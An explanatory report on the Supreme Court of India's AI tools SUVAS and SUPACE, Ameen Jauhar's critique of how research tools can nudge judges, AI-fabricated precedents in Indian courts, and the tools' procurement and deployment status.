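# Ameen Jauhar on the Supreme Court of India's AI tools, SUPACE and SUVAS

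## What are SUPACE and SUVAS, and who is Ameen Jauhar?

SUPACE and SUVAS are two AI tools that the Supreme Court of India introduced between 2019 and 2021. SUVAS, short for Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software (*vidhik anuvaad* is Hindi for "legal translation"), translates court documents between English and other Indian languages. SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court's Efficiency, is a research tool for judges that searches a case file, extracts facts and helps the user prepare a summary. Ameen Jauhar is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who worked with the Court's technology committees and wrote publicly over the same years about how courts should adopt AI.

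### The backlog and the language gap

India's courts have over 50 million pending cases, according to Premanandh's *From Courtrooms to Code*. Some of the delay comes from paperwork. The courts ran on paper for most of their history, and according to the Supreme Court's *White Paper on AI* (2025), cases slowed down as files moved from desk to desk, went missing or decayed. In 2007 the judiciary and the law ministry started the eCourts project, a national programme to digitise the courts. In its first phase, up to 2015, the project mostly bought computers, networks and server rooms. In the second, it gave the district courts common case-tracking software, introduced electronic filing and set up a public database of pending cases.

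Only the third phase, which began in 2023, has a budget line for AI. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas gives the phase's total as ₹7,210 crore (a crore is ten million), of which ₹53.57 crore, less than one per cent, is for "Future Technological Advancement", a heading that includes AI. SUVAS and SUPACE both predate this budget.

The second problem is language. India's Constitution lists 22 languages, and trial courts work in the language of their region, while the higher courts work mainly in English. A litigant can win or lose an appeal and be unable to read the judgment. In November 2018, Business Standard reported, President Ram Nath Kovind reminded an audience of judges about his earlier request for certified translations of judgments, and hoped that every high court would be issuing them by Constitution Day 2019. The Supreme Court began posting judgments in six regional languages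 in July 2019, but people translated them by hand, and the translations did not cover daily orders, the short records of what the court did at each hearing.

Documents also have to be translated from regional languages into English, and waiting for these translations adds directly to the backlog. In the news site ThePrint's 2020 article *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*, registry officials explained that the papers in a criminal appeal (the first police report, the chargesheet, the trial court's judgment) are normally in a regional language, and that the registry will not list the appeal for hearing until someone has translated them. For poor appellants on legal aid, the legal services authority usually had to find and hire an outside translator, and their appeals were delayed until the translation was done.

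### SUVAS

The Court launched SUVAS on 26 November 2019, Constitution Day, at a ceremony that Kovind attended. Its press release of the day before, which SCC Online (2019) published, describes a "machine-assisted translation tool" for English judicial documents, orders and judgments, able to work into nine regional languages "and vice versa". The release calls this the first step in bringing AI into the judicial domain. The Court had formed its AI Committee, a group of judges that oversees such projects, the same year, with Justice L. Nageswara Rao in the chair. (The committee still exists. Under Justice P.S. Narasimha it produced the draft rules on AI in courts that the Supreme Court published for comment in June 2026, as the Supreme Court Observer (2026) reports.)

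Developers train a translation program of this type on a large number of sentence pairs, each giving the same sentence in two languages, rather than on a dictionary or grammar book. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its translation of the first sentence in a pair comes close to the second, then applies the patterns it has learned to new sentences. Its translations depend heavily on the training pairs, which is why a court would want its own tool. In court, a "stay" is an order that halts proceedings and a "suit" is a civil case, but a program trained mainly on news or web pages will lean towards the everyday meanings, a visit and something to wear. According to the *White Paper on AI*, SUVAS was trained on legal text.

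The first nine languages were Marathi, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil, Telugu, Punjabi, Gujarati, Malayalam and Bengali. A registry official told ThePrint in 2020 that the Court was testing its translation tools to reach more than 90 per cent accuracy, and that people would deal with the remaining 10 per cent. By then, the Court had shared the tools with 15 high courts for testing and advised those courts to use them.

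The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the official did not tell ThePrint whether it referred to words, sentences or whole documents. A judgment may still be usable if one sentence in ten is clumsy, but not if one word in ten is wrong. Human translators who correct the remaining tenth also have to check all of the output against the original, because the errors are not marked.

Chief Justice Sharad Arvind Bobde, who had taken office only days before the launch, seems to have had that fuller check in mind. In the speech that introduced SUVAS, printed in full in ThePrint's *'AI can improve judicial system's efficiency'*, he said that the Court would go on using human translators "to validate and correct" the software's output. Some months later, the registry official said that the tools would cut manual work to a "minimal requirement". The same official also insisted that the Court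 would not publish a translation with a disclaimer attached, because it wanted the text to be authentic before anyone saw it. Cutting manual work that far conflicts with ensuring authenticity unless the software is very good.

The direction of translation also matters. An error in the Tamil version of a Supreme Court judgment misleads the reader, but the English original still governs. Mistranslating a police report into English is more serious because the translation goes into the file that the judges will read before they decide the appeal.

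### SUPACE

SUPACE followed on 6 April 2021. *Won't Let Artificial Intelligence Do Decision Making* (Ojha, 2021) reports that at the launch Justice Rao credited Bobde with the idea and said it had taken two years to take shape. Rao argued for the tool on the grounds that a judge's work in India consists largely of processing the facts in the file and the earlier judgments that bear on them, and that software could catalogue both.

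OpenGov Asia, a publication on government technology, described how the portal worked. A judge or researcher logs in and sees the cases in the database, along with their files, summaries, tasks, and the people working on them. One search box covers every file. The user then works through four parts of the portal.

The first is File Preview. The user opens a case file, typically a PDF, and the portal can convert it into text and search it. The later parts presumably draw on this text, so any errors in the conversion would carry over into them.

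Next comes the Chatbot, which gives short answers from the case documents to typed or spoken questions such as "What is the matter about?" The user can open the source to check an answer. The chatbot also suggests further questions, and the user can print the whole set of questions and answers. Another sample question was "Which fundamental rights of the petitioner are violated?" Taken literally, that is the question the petitioner has asked the court to decide. A program working from the file can presumably only list the violations the petitioner alleges, but a hurried reader might mistake those allegations for established violations.

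Logic Gate, the third part, supplies the chatbot with its facts. It sorts what it extracts under four headings (synopsis, frequently asked questions, evidence and case law), which give the user an overview of the case and a chronology, among other things. OpenGov Asia predicted in April 2021 that, with enough training, the chatbot would "in the near future" be able to answer any question about a case, factual or contextual.

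The last part, Notebook, is a word processor. The user gathers the extracted material into a summary, can add notes by dictation, and can produce a printed or electronic document without typing.

SUPACE takes case files and questions and returns answers, a chronology, relevant precedents and a draft summary. The portal as described does not recommend an outcome. SUPACE appeared about a year and a half before ChatGPT, and the 2021 accounts of it are mostly about extracting, locating and collating information, whereas a description of a newer system would be about generating text.

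Rao announced that the AI Committee would first try SUPACE with judges hearing criminal matters in the Bombay and Delhi High Courts, not with Supreme Court judges. A sub-committee would look into AI for the tribunals that award compensation after road accidents. Justice N.V. Ramana, whom the government had named as the next chief justice, thought SUPACE would help with both kinds of case.

Bobde spent much of the launch addressing the fear that SUPACE would automate decisions. Bobde said most people associate "artificial intelligence" with automated decisions, but that the fear was unwarranted for this system. SUPACE would collect the relevant facts and law for the judge, and the judiciary would not use it beyond that. Ojha quotes the chief justice as saying, "We are not going to let it spill over decision making." Bobde thought it would be disastrous to let a machine decide cases about human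 problems. Bobde also assured court staff that no post would disappear, and said the registry's officers might get home earlier, as had happened when the Bombay High Court brought in computers.

The promise was consistent with Bobde's 2019 speech on SUVAS, in which he said that technology may aid a judge but "is not a substitute for one". But it was a statement of intent by a chief justice whose successor was in the room. It described how the designers meant judges to use SUPACE, not what would happen if a judge relied on it more heavily than that. The Court's draft rules on the subject came five years later.

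### Ameen Jauhar

Jauhar graduated in law from the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences in 2012, worked in the regulatory and policy team of the law firm J. Sagar Associates, and has practised before the Supreme Court, the Delhi High Court and various tribunals. He then took a master's degree at University College London on the use of research evidence in policymaking. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, gives these details in a biography on its page for a January 2024 opinion piece in the Financial Express. At Vidhi, Jauhar was a senior resident fellow and led its centre for research on law and technology.

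Jauhar was also a senior fellow on Vidhi's judicial reform programme, JALDI (Hindi for "quickly"), and worked on its engagement with the Supreme Court's AI and eCourts committees. Jauhar was thus contributing to the Court's thinking about AI while commenting on it in public. This could make the comments better informed, because Jauhar had a closer view of the committees than most critics of court technology, but also less independent, because Jauhar had working relations with them to maintain. Vidhi gives no dates for the engagement, so it is unclear whether it had begun when Jauhar first wrote on the subject.

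That first piece, *Can artificial intelligence help reform Indian courts?* (Jauhar, 2019), appeared in the Hindustan Times on 29 November 2019, three days after the SUVAS launch. Jauhar did not name SUVAS and was looking further ahead. He imagined a "case-query tool" that would give a judge precise answers to questions about a bail application, which is quite close to the chatbot the Court demonstrated sixteen months later.

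Jauhar had two immediate worries. The first was that court data would be open to abuse, because machine learning needs large amounts of data and India then had a constitutional right to privacy but no data protection statute to specify what it required. The second was a belief Jauhar found common among AI's supporters, that software would rid courtrooms of judges' biases. Jauhar called this factually wrong. Software can take on bias from incomplete or outdated data and from the people who design it, and if a whole court system uses the software, that bias will spread throughout the system.

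Jauhar did not oppose the technology. Given a choice between avoiding AI in courts and taking steps to get the most from it while limiting the damage, Jauhar wrote that the answer "must always be the latter". Jauhar recommended building the tools up gradually, collecting feedback from users and studying the effects at intervals, letting policy develop with the technology on the basis of evidence, and training the people who would work with it. Jauhar's criticisms of SUPACE and SUVAS are best read as conditions for a project that Jauhar wanted the Court to pursue.

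On 24 July 2020 Jauhar was one of four speakers at a student law review's webinar on AI, recorded in RGNUL Student Research Review's *Traversing the Contours of AI* (2020). The most substantial document is a strategy paper, "Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System", which Bobde released on 15 April 2021, nine days after launching SUPACE. Vidhi had prepared it jointly with a legal research academy at the institute TCG CREST. TCG CREST's *Launch of strategy paper on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists six authors: Jauhar, Vaidehi Misra and Arghya Sengupta from Vidhi; Partha P. Chakrabarti and Saptarishi Ghosh from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur; and Kripabandhu Ghosh from a science institute in Kolkata. The paper is therefore evidence of what Jauhar was willing to sign, but its individual arguments may have started with any of the six.

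*Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System*, a paper from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, surveys how courts abroad use AI, sets out short-term and long-term risks (including the loss of judges' own judgment), and ends with a roadmap and a draft charter of principles, according to Vidhi's summary. Under the roadmap, courts would start with administrative tools and learn from them before adopting tools that bear on decisions. The summary calls SUPACE "a court administration tool", which would place it in the safer first group. That label is generous, because SUPACE mainly deals with the facts and law of a case.

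The paper was close to the Court, judging by both the guest list at its release and its contents. Justice Rao, chair of the AI Committee, spoke at the release along with Bobde. The paper also identified road accident compensation as a field for AI. Rao had just announced a sub-committee for the same field, though outsiders can't tell who gave whom the idea. ThePrint's *Using AI tools in judicial process can improve justice delivery* quotes the paper's proposal for a tool that would gather the documents in a claim and extract what the judge needs to determine whether compensation is due, who must pay it and how much.

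After the strategy paper, Jauhar commented on AI in the courts to the press. Jauhar has since left Vidhi and is now data governance lead at CABI, an international non-profit that works mainly on agriculture, and an associate research fellow at the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The centre's profile, *Ameen Jauhar*, lists two co-authored papers from 2024, both on participatory approaches to developing and governing AI. No statement by Jauhar about SUPACE or SUVAS from 2024 to 2026 was found.

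## Can a tool that only assists a judge still affect the decision?

The Supreme Court says the software gathers material and the judge decides. Bobde promised this when he launched SUPACE, and the official position has changed little since. Pandit and Zaffar report in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (2026) that officials stress SUPACE makes no recommendations or decisions. Chief Justice Surya Kant said in March 2026 that AI should handle data and reduce delay without replacing human judgment, according to Rediff's *AI in Judiciary* (2026). The Northlines reports that the Court's draft rules of June 2026 also keep human oversight central.

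In *The judge and the bot*, a May 2023 article on AI in Indian courts in The Signal's newsletter, Jauhar said that the Court's e-Committee, which oversees the eCourts project, says it does not want algorithms to play a role in adjudication. But Jauhar described adjudication as "a cycle of processes" that includes research and reading commentary, "meaning you're indirectly nudged in a particular direction". Jauhar did not name SUPACE in this remark, though the article discusses it later. DAKSH's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Judiciary* (2022) had already made the related point that administrative decisions affect judicial ones, and asked what the courts had done to keep their guarantee about judges' decision-making.

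A bail case prompted the article. In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court asked ChatGPT how the law treats bail when assailants act with cruelty. According to The Signal, Chitkara had already reasoned towards refusing bail and added the chatbot's answer afterwards, for "a broader picture", but Pandit and Zaffar write that he stopped the hearing to type the question. The order matters because software that a judge consults after reaching a view can't have done much to shape it, whereas a research tool like SUPACE comes in near the start.

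### Five precedents out of fifty

Jauhar's remark leaves out most of the steps, which an invented case can help fill in. Someone accused of a violent assault applies for bail. There are fifty relevant earlier rulings, and courts granted bail in half of them and refused it in the other half. The judge searches a research tool for rulings on bail in cases of cruelty, and it returns four refusals and one grant.

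Nobody has told this judge to refuse bail, but the law now looks lopsided when it is divided. Chance could explain some of that. If the tool picked five of the fifty rulings at random, it would produce a split of at least four to one, in one direction or the other, about 35 per cent of the time. Chance would favour the accused as often as it hurt them, but a ranking rule might not. Judges who refuse bail tend to dwell on the brutality of the attack, while judges who grant it might write mostly about weak evidence or a long wait for trial. A rule that searches for the word "cruelty" would then consistently rank the refusals first.

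Some real tools rank by keyword. JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges in Pakistan, searches 129,235 judgments and statutes with a standard formula that scores passages by how well their words match the query. It passes the ten highest-scoring passages to a language model, which writes the answer (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, *Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). The model can also draw on what it learned in training, but a ruling outside those ten passages is much less likely to reach the judge.

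The summary further narrows what the judge sees. "Courts generally refuse bail where the assault was cruel" accurately describes the five rulings but not all fifty. It may also omit the fact that decided the one case where bail was granted, for example that the accused had spent two years in jail awaiting trial. A judge with enough time would read all fifty rulings and notice, but Indian trial judges may have hundreds of active files at once and may read only the five, or only the summary.

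Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes each of these steps matter more. Jauhar told The Signal that humans make mistakes too, but spoke of "the compounding effect" that automation bias and AI hallucinations (made-up output that looks genuine) can have on justice. Suppose a tool gets one summary in ten wrong. A judge who catches nine errors in ten lets through one bad summary in a hundred, while a judge who has come to trust the same tool and catches only half lets through five in a hundred.

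The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's summary of the 2021 strategy paper that Jauhar co-wrote lists preserving human judgment and judges' autonomy (pages 14–15 of the paper) among the short-term challenges. In passages quoted by ThePrint, the paper cites research that found people tend to use computer systems to save effort rather than to decide better. It adds that judges with heavy caseloads and too few resources might use such systems without applying their own minds, and that decision support "might not improve adjudication, but rather make it worse".

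That worry concerns judges who stop being diligent. Jauhar's 2023 argument goes further, because a tool can nudge even a judge who carefully reads everything it supplies. The argument also conflicts with the paper's own classification of the "discovery and review of evidentiary documents" as administrative work, which it hardly is if choosing what a judge reads can influence the ruling.

### Bias, stagnation and independence

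The strategy paper (pages 13–14) repeats Jauhar's 2019 argument, which drew on an Obama administration report, that software can pick up biases from its data and its developers.

Indian criminal records lend some support to this concern. Muslims are about 14.2 per cent of the population but 18.7 per cent of undertrial prisoners (people in jail awaiting or undergoing trial), according to Pandit and Zaffar. For Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, the figures are 16.6 and about 21 per cent. A program that learned to predict risk from such records might treat membership of these groups as a sign of danger. SUPACE, as its makers described it, does not predict risk. In a research tool, bias would have to enter less obviously, for instance if a case synopsis repeated a police officer's slur on the accused's community as fact.

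In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. The opposite was true of professional judges in the same experiment. So software can lack a bias that judges have, if sympathy counts as a bias. But sympathy may be part of the judge's job in a bail hearing, where the judge has discretion to consider an applicant's age or health. The experiment doesn't contradict Jauhar, who claimed only that software has biases of its own.

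The long-term risks the paper raises (pages 16–17) are more speculative. One is "value lock-in", in which the law stagnates because old rules become immune to revision. In the bail example, judges would cite the four refusals because the tool found them, and a tool that gave weight to citations would then rank them higher still. The twenty-five grants would remain good law but go largely unread. Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect a broader shift from discretionary moral judgment towards "codified justice". The law has always relied on precedent, though, and a good search tool might just as well recover a forgotten ruling, depending on how it ranks cases.

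The other long-term worry is that courts might become a weaker check on the government and the legislature. The government is a party to many court cases, so judges' independence would suffer if officials, or a company that depended on them, controlled what judges found when they searched. Christoph Winter, a legal philosopher listed by TCG CREST as a speaker at the paper's launch, raises a similar concern in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, where the threat to independence comes from a general shift of power from human intuition to advanced AI. The strategy paper's worry likewise concerns an "AI-centric judicial system", which is very different from a search portal being tested by a few judges.

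### Clerks, checking and delay

Clerks and ordinary legal databases also pick five cases out of fifty, so if selection is influence, judges were influenced long before SUPACE. They can deal with that influence by checking the sources themselves. One judge, interviewed for research described in Village Magazine, lets a judicial assistant do research and draw up a chronology, but then goes to the cases and the individual documents before writing the judgment. SUPACE's users can do the same, since the portal lets them open the source of an answer.

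Opening the source is a good way to catch a made-up case or a bad summary. It does little to catch omissions, because carefully reading five rulings will not reveal the forty-five the tool left out. In an adversarial hearing, the better safeguard is the accused's lawyer, who has every reason to cite rulings that granted bail. This works less well when that lawyer is overworked or absent, which is common enough in bail courts.

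An AI tool's influence differs from a clerk's mainly in being more uniform. A clerk who favours strict rulings affects one judge, and another judge's clerk may lean the other way, but a national tool with the same bias affects every judge who uses it. A judge can also ask a clerk why a case is missing from the list, and knows from experience how far to trust the answer. Software tends to look more neutral than a junior lawyer does. Matheus Puppe, a Brazilian lawyer who studies AI and law, told Pandit and Zaffar that distortions in a legal system gain "a veneer of scientific legitimacy" once they become algorithms. But uniformity also has an advantage, because a court can test one ranking rule and correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with thousands of clerks.

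The argument that AI tools reduce delay is harder to answer. A 2018 government paper estimated that India would need 324 years to clear its backlog at the rate of the time. Pandit and Zaffar report that in 2025 a High Court acquitted three men who had spent 38 years in prison for a 1982 murder. A slight bias in the search results seems minor compared with such delays, and Jauhar, who wanted courts to adopt AI, would presumably agree that delay does harm. But this reply conflicts with the one about checking sources, because the tool saves time partly by reducing how much the judge reads, and every check uses some of the time saved. Surya Kant has remarked from the bench that AI is adding to the courts' work, because staff now have to verify that the citations exist.

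### Invented precedents in a land case

An Indian trial court has already relied on false material from an AI tool. In a suit over land in Andhra Pradesh, the court appointed a commissioner to record the property's physical features, and the defendants objected to the commissioner's report. On 19 August 2025 the court dismissed their objections, relying on four earlier decisions that did not exist.

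The defendants went to the High Court, which recognised that AI had invented the four decisions. The court accepted that the junior judge had made the error in good faith, according to Nidhi's *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (2026). It told trial courts to "remain vigilant" when using AI (quoted in Verdictum, 2026). It then considered the dispute on its merits and upheld the ruling.

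The Supreme Court took a harsher view. In its order of 27 February 2026, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), Justice Narasimha, the chair of the AI Committee, and Justice Alok Aradhe declared that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but "a misconduct". They also barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report for the time being. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 5 May the judges asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up an expert committee, and said they did not want to prohibit AI.

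It is not entirely clear who used the AI. Shrivastava writes that a litigant cited the fake cases, while the order refers to the trial court "deploying" them. The order does not name the tool, and neither it nor the press reports connect the case with SUPACE or SUVAS.

The case supports Jauhar's argument less than it seems to. It shows that AI output can enter a judge's reasons without anyone in the courtroom stopping it, which is automation bias or something close to it. But the output may not have changed the result, since the High Court reached the same one after discounting the fake decisions. The fakes were also easier to detect than a skewed selection of real decisions would have been, because the defendants could show that the four decisions did not exist.

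In a second case, in July 2026, the Supreme Court went further. The National Company Law Tribunal had relied on fake precedents in an insolvency dispute, and the Court set aside both its order and that of the appellate tribunal above it. The Court held that a decision resting on such material is "no decision in the eyes of law", according to *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (IANS, 2026). It added that judges who rely on non-existent precedents commit a serious lapse, according to *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026). By accepting that false research can void a ruling, the Court comes close to conceding Jauhar's premise that research is part of the decision.

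### An experiment with 1,559 judges

The best evidence on how judges use such a tool comes from Pakistan, whose courts share India's common-law roots and heavy caseloads. Mehmood and colleagues randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it, a second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a control group of 182 took only the general course. Judges who attended the JudgeGPT lectures submitted about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those who received JudgeGPT with the general course submitted 25 more.

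Courts with a larger share of specifically trained judges closed more cases. In a district with the median share, about 20 per cent, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. That seems a lot, because if the whole gain came from a fifth of the judges, each would have had to close nearly a third more cases. The estimate compares districts rather than individual judges and uses only one year of records after the first training. Appeals did not rise, and the quality of written judgments, which an AI model graded and two lawyers spot-checked, if anything improved slightly.

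These results favour the Court's side of the argument, but the chat logs support it less clearly. Nearly 60 per cent of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the point and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges delegated the substance, asking JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input of their own. They did so even though, as IPRI (2025) notes, Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify the tool's references and keep human oversight, and had warned of automation bias.

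The training moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, where hallucination is most likely, and towards improving and summarising text. Mehmood and colleagues count summaries among the safer uses. That is probably right for hallucination, but by Jauhar's argument, summaries are one of the places where the nudge happens.

Research on an older kind of court software gives some reason to doubt that nudges are strong. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of studies on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review concentrates on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. It is easier for a judge to disagree with a score than to notice that a precedent is missing from the screen. To measure how the selection of precedents affects decisions, researchers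 would have to give two groups of judges the same bail file with differently ranked precedents and compare their orders. The Pakistani experiment measured speed, appeals and writing instead.

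## What became of the tools, and what has the public been told?

Outside researchers could not run that experiment on SUPACE without access to the portal, or at least an account of how it ranks precedents. There is no sign that the Court has offered either.

Complaints about transparency in court AI often confuse whether anyone can explain a tool's output with whether the court discloses what it bought, from whom, on what terms and how the tool performed in tests. A court could publish its entire contract for a program whose rankings nobody can explain, or keep secret the contract for a plain keyword search that any lawyer could follow.

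### Explaining an answer

The strategy paper that Jauhar co-wrote discusses explainability on pages 12–13. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026), two Indian research groups that studied AI in the courts for the UN Development Programme, consider a system explainable if people can trace its inputs, outputs and functioning. They add that explanations should be in plain language and available in several Indian languages.

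SUPACE meets part of this standard, since a user can open the source of an answer. The source shows where a fact came from, but not why the tool put five rulings ahead of forty-five others. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) likewise objects that neither judges nor litigants can know how SUPACE prioritises precedents.

In the invented bail case, the accused's lawyer would benefit from learning that the five rulings came first because they used the word "cruelty" most often. The lawyer could then search for other words. Many newer search programs can't be explained so simply. They turn each document into a long list of numbers and rank documents by how close their numbers are to those of the query. A developer can print the scores, but they don't amount to a reason that a lawyer could dispute. The Court has not made clear which method SUPACE uses.

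Even a good explanation of a tool doesn't help a litigant who doesn't know the tool was used. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab describe a pilot court in Delhi that tells litigants and lawyers when software is transcribing evidence. A stenographer checks the transcript, and the witness and the presiding officer sign it before it joins the case file, but a research tool produces no comparable document to sign.

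### What the Court disclosed about SUPACE

No statement by Jauhar on how the Court procured SUPACE or SUVAS is known, so the criticism here comes from others. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in *Keeping Pace with Supace* (2021), written a month after the launch, that the Court had published no rules, proposal or policy plan for either SUPACE or the AI Committee. The committee was missing from the Court's list of committees, which the Court had updated two days earlier. The YouTube video of the launch had also become private.

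A court might reasonably take more than a month to write rules so that it can run a trial first, but people were still asking basic questions three years later. Extracts on CaseMine, a legal database, show applicants using India's freedom of information law to ask which rule authorised SUPACE and whether litigants had a right to know when the Court used it to reach a judgment. In April 2024 the Court's information officer called such questions "presumptive". Another applicant had asked for records of the AI Committee's meetings on SUPACE's design. Disputes over these requests were still reaching the Central Information Commission, the appeals body, in July 2025.

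"Presumptive" sounds evasive, but the officer may have meant that a question about what happens when judges use SUPACE presumes that they use it, and perhaps they did not. If so, the officer could have said plainly that judges were not using it, as a minister did eleven months later.

The public learned about the developer from the press. According to BloombergQuint's *Startup Street Making Supreme Court Judges Lives Easier With AI*, few people knew that a start-up, ManCorp Innovation Labs, had helped build the SUPACE portal. ManCorp had a team of 40, no outside investors, and a development office in Pune. Its chief executive, Manthan Trivedi, said the work began with pilots at two High Courts. ManCorp built a chatbot to review documents in Jharkhand and software in Patna that suggested which judges should hear a case, based on their record of expertise. Trivedi said the Supreme Court adopted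 these features in SUPACE after the pilots succeeded.

The Jharkhand chatbot matches what the Court demonstrated in 2021. The Patna software is more puzzling, because the launch descriptions of SUPACE don't mention choosing judges, and the choice of judge can matter more to a litigant than anything a research tool does. Trivedi did not specify how much of the Patna software the Court took over.

Trivedi also said the system would become "more intelligent with every use", which raises the question of whose case files it would learn from. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that during a pilot, vendors may see pleadings that are not open to the public, and that courts cannot verify a vendor's promises about what it does with them. Trivedi argued that because regulation always lags behind technology, companies had to regulate themselves in the meantime, though he hoped for some outside regulation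 too. The article gives no price, contract terms or test results.

### How courts acquire AI

The Supreme Court has bought other AI tools more openly. Four months before the SUPACE launch, it invited proposals for software to check new filings for defects (*Developing Artificial Intelligence Solution for automation of scrutiny of cases*, 2020). In May 2023 it published a tender for AI transcription. One notice reported 14 effective bids and listed bidders who were to give demonstrations (Supreme Court of India, 2023), and another named the five that had passed the technical evaluation (Supreme Court of India, 2024). A similar notice for SUPACE may exist, but none has been found.

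DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab spent six months interviewing judges, registry officials and vendors, and visited courts that use AI. They describe how courts acquire AI as "often ad hoc and relationship-based". A vendor approaches a judge or registrar, demonstrates the product and offers a free trial. The trial may then run for months with no end date or agreed measure of success, which the researchers call a "perpetual pilot". Some courts prefer free trials because the vendor can earn its money from law firms. But a court that relies on a free tool is in a weak position if the vendor starts charging or withdraws it. In one case, a judicial officer bought an AI tool out of the "computer equipment" budget.

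The interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders can't check these stories. The researchers also did not investigate how the Court acquired SUPACE in particular, but Trivedi's account of pilots that grew into a national product fits the pattern.

An open tender would not have resolved every concern. The transcription tender barred the supplier from sharing data with third parties and required human oversight and yearly staff training. But DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that it did not explicitly require anyone to keep the training data free of bias or assess the model's weaknesses. The draft Regulations of June 2026 have clauses on procurement and audit, but Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R (2026), in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, still raise concerns about transparency in dealings with private companies.

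### SUPACE after the launch

In the year SUPACE launched, BloombergQuint described it as a platform that the Court "has deployed". But on 20 March 2025 the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the upper house of Parliament that SUPACE was "in an experimental stage of development". His written answer, the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025), says the Court might deploy it after obtaining graphics processors and other specialised chips. He gave the lower house the same status on 8 August, in the ministry's *AI in Legal System* (2025).

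Graphics processors carry out many simple calculations at once, which is what most modern AI programs need. A service for many judges with thousands of pages each takes far more computing power than a demonstration on a few case files. The Court could have rented the power from a cloud company, but the case files would then have left its own machines, and Indian courts are keen to control where their data is stored. That may be why it was waiting to buy. Neither answer explains why the Court launched a tool four years before it had the hardware to run it. Perhaps its plans had become more ambitious than the 2021 version.

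In the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), published on 11 February, the government seemed to contradict itself about whether courts use SUPACE. The opening summary names SUPACE among the tools through which AI "is supporting courts", but a more detailed passage further down describes it as experimental and "not yet deployed for regular judicial use". That passage agrees with both of Meghwal's answers, so the summary is probably loosely worded.

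Others have been equally imprecise about SUPACE. The Law Advice's *AI Should Support, Not Replace Judges* reports a speech in which Justice Manmohan of the Supreme Court listed it among tools "already functioning". A July 2026 commentary in the Supreme Court Observer treated it as a tool the Court already used. These are passing mentions, whereas Meghwal was answering a direct question with information from the Court.

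The statements can all be true if a few judges have tried SUPACE but it never came into regular use. The trials planned for the Bombay and Delhi High Courts may not have taken place, since no results from them have surfaced. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, also writing in February 2026, found little information on whether judges were using the tool. No later official announcement of a wider rollout has come to light.

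### LegRAA, a second research assistant

The government's National Informatics Centre, which supplies much of the courts' software, built another research tool, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA). The Court's *White Paper on AI*, by Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), describes it as a generative AI system that draws on more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments. LegRAA analyses pleadings, judgments and statutes, and produces briefs, summaries organised by legal issue and lists of precedents. It does much the same job as SUPACE but generates more of the text itself.

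In November 2025 the white paper described LegRAA as already in use. But on 31 July 2026 Meghwal told the lower house that it was still in pilot testing, according to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). Both statements may be right, since judges in a pilot are using the tool. The IANS report does not mention SUPACE. LegRAA may be replacing SUPACE, though no official appears to have said so.

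LegRAA is more transparent than SUPACE was in one respect, because the government has publicly named its developer from the start. But naming the developer does not make the tool's output explainable. The Press Information Bureau says LegRAA has no role in recommending outcomes or drafting judgments autonomously, but a list of precedents is the kind of output that Jauhar thought could nudge a judge.

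### SUVAS and the 36,000 judgments

SUVAS started slowly. In January 2023, more than three years after SUVAS was launched, the Supreme Court Observer counted 2,283 translations on eSCR, the Court's free online law reports, which then held 34,015 judgments. By 2 December 2023 there were 31,184 translations in 16 languages, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Promotion of Hindi in Higher Courts* (2024). People had a lot to do with the increase. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab cite a report in The Hindu that retired High Court judges and law clerks were helping the software.

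Accounts of SUVAS often put the number of translated judgments at about 36,000, sometimes for Hindi alone and sometimes for all languages. Bhaskar and colleagues write that SUVAS enabled the translation of about 36,000 judgments into 19 languages "in 2023 alone". Later official counts appear in India Education Diary's *Supreme Court Adopts AI for Translation and Legal Research* (2024), in a 2024 answer to the Rajya Sabha (the upper house of Parliament), and in IANS's *Over 42,500 Supreme Court judgments translated into regional languages using AI*.

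| Date of count | Hindi | Other languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2,106 | 177 | Supreme Court Observer |
| 2 December 2023 | 21,908 | 9,276 | Ministry of Law and Justice |
| 5 August 2024 | 36,271 | 17,142 | India Education Diary |
| 27 September 2024 | 36,302 | 37,661 | Rajya Sabha |
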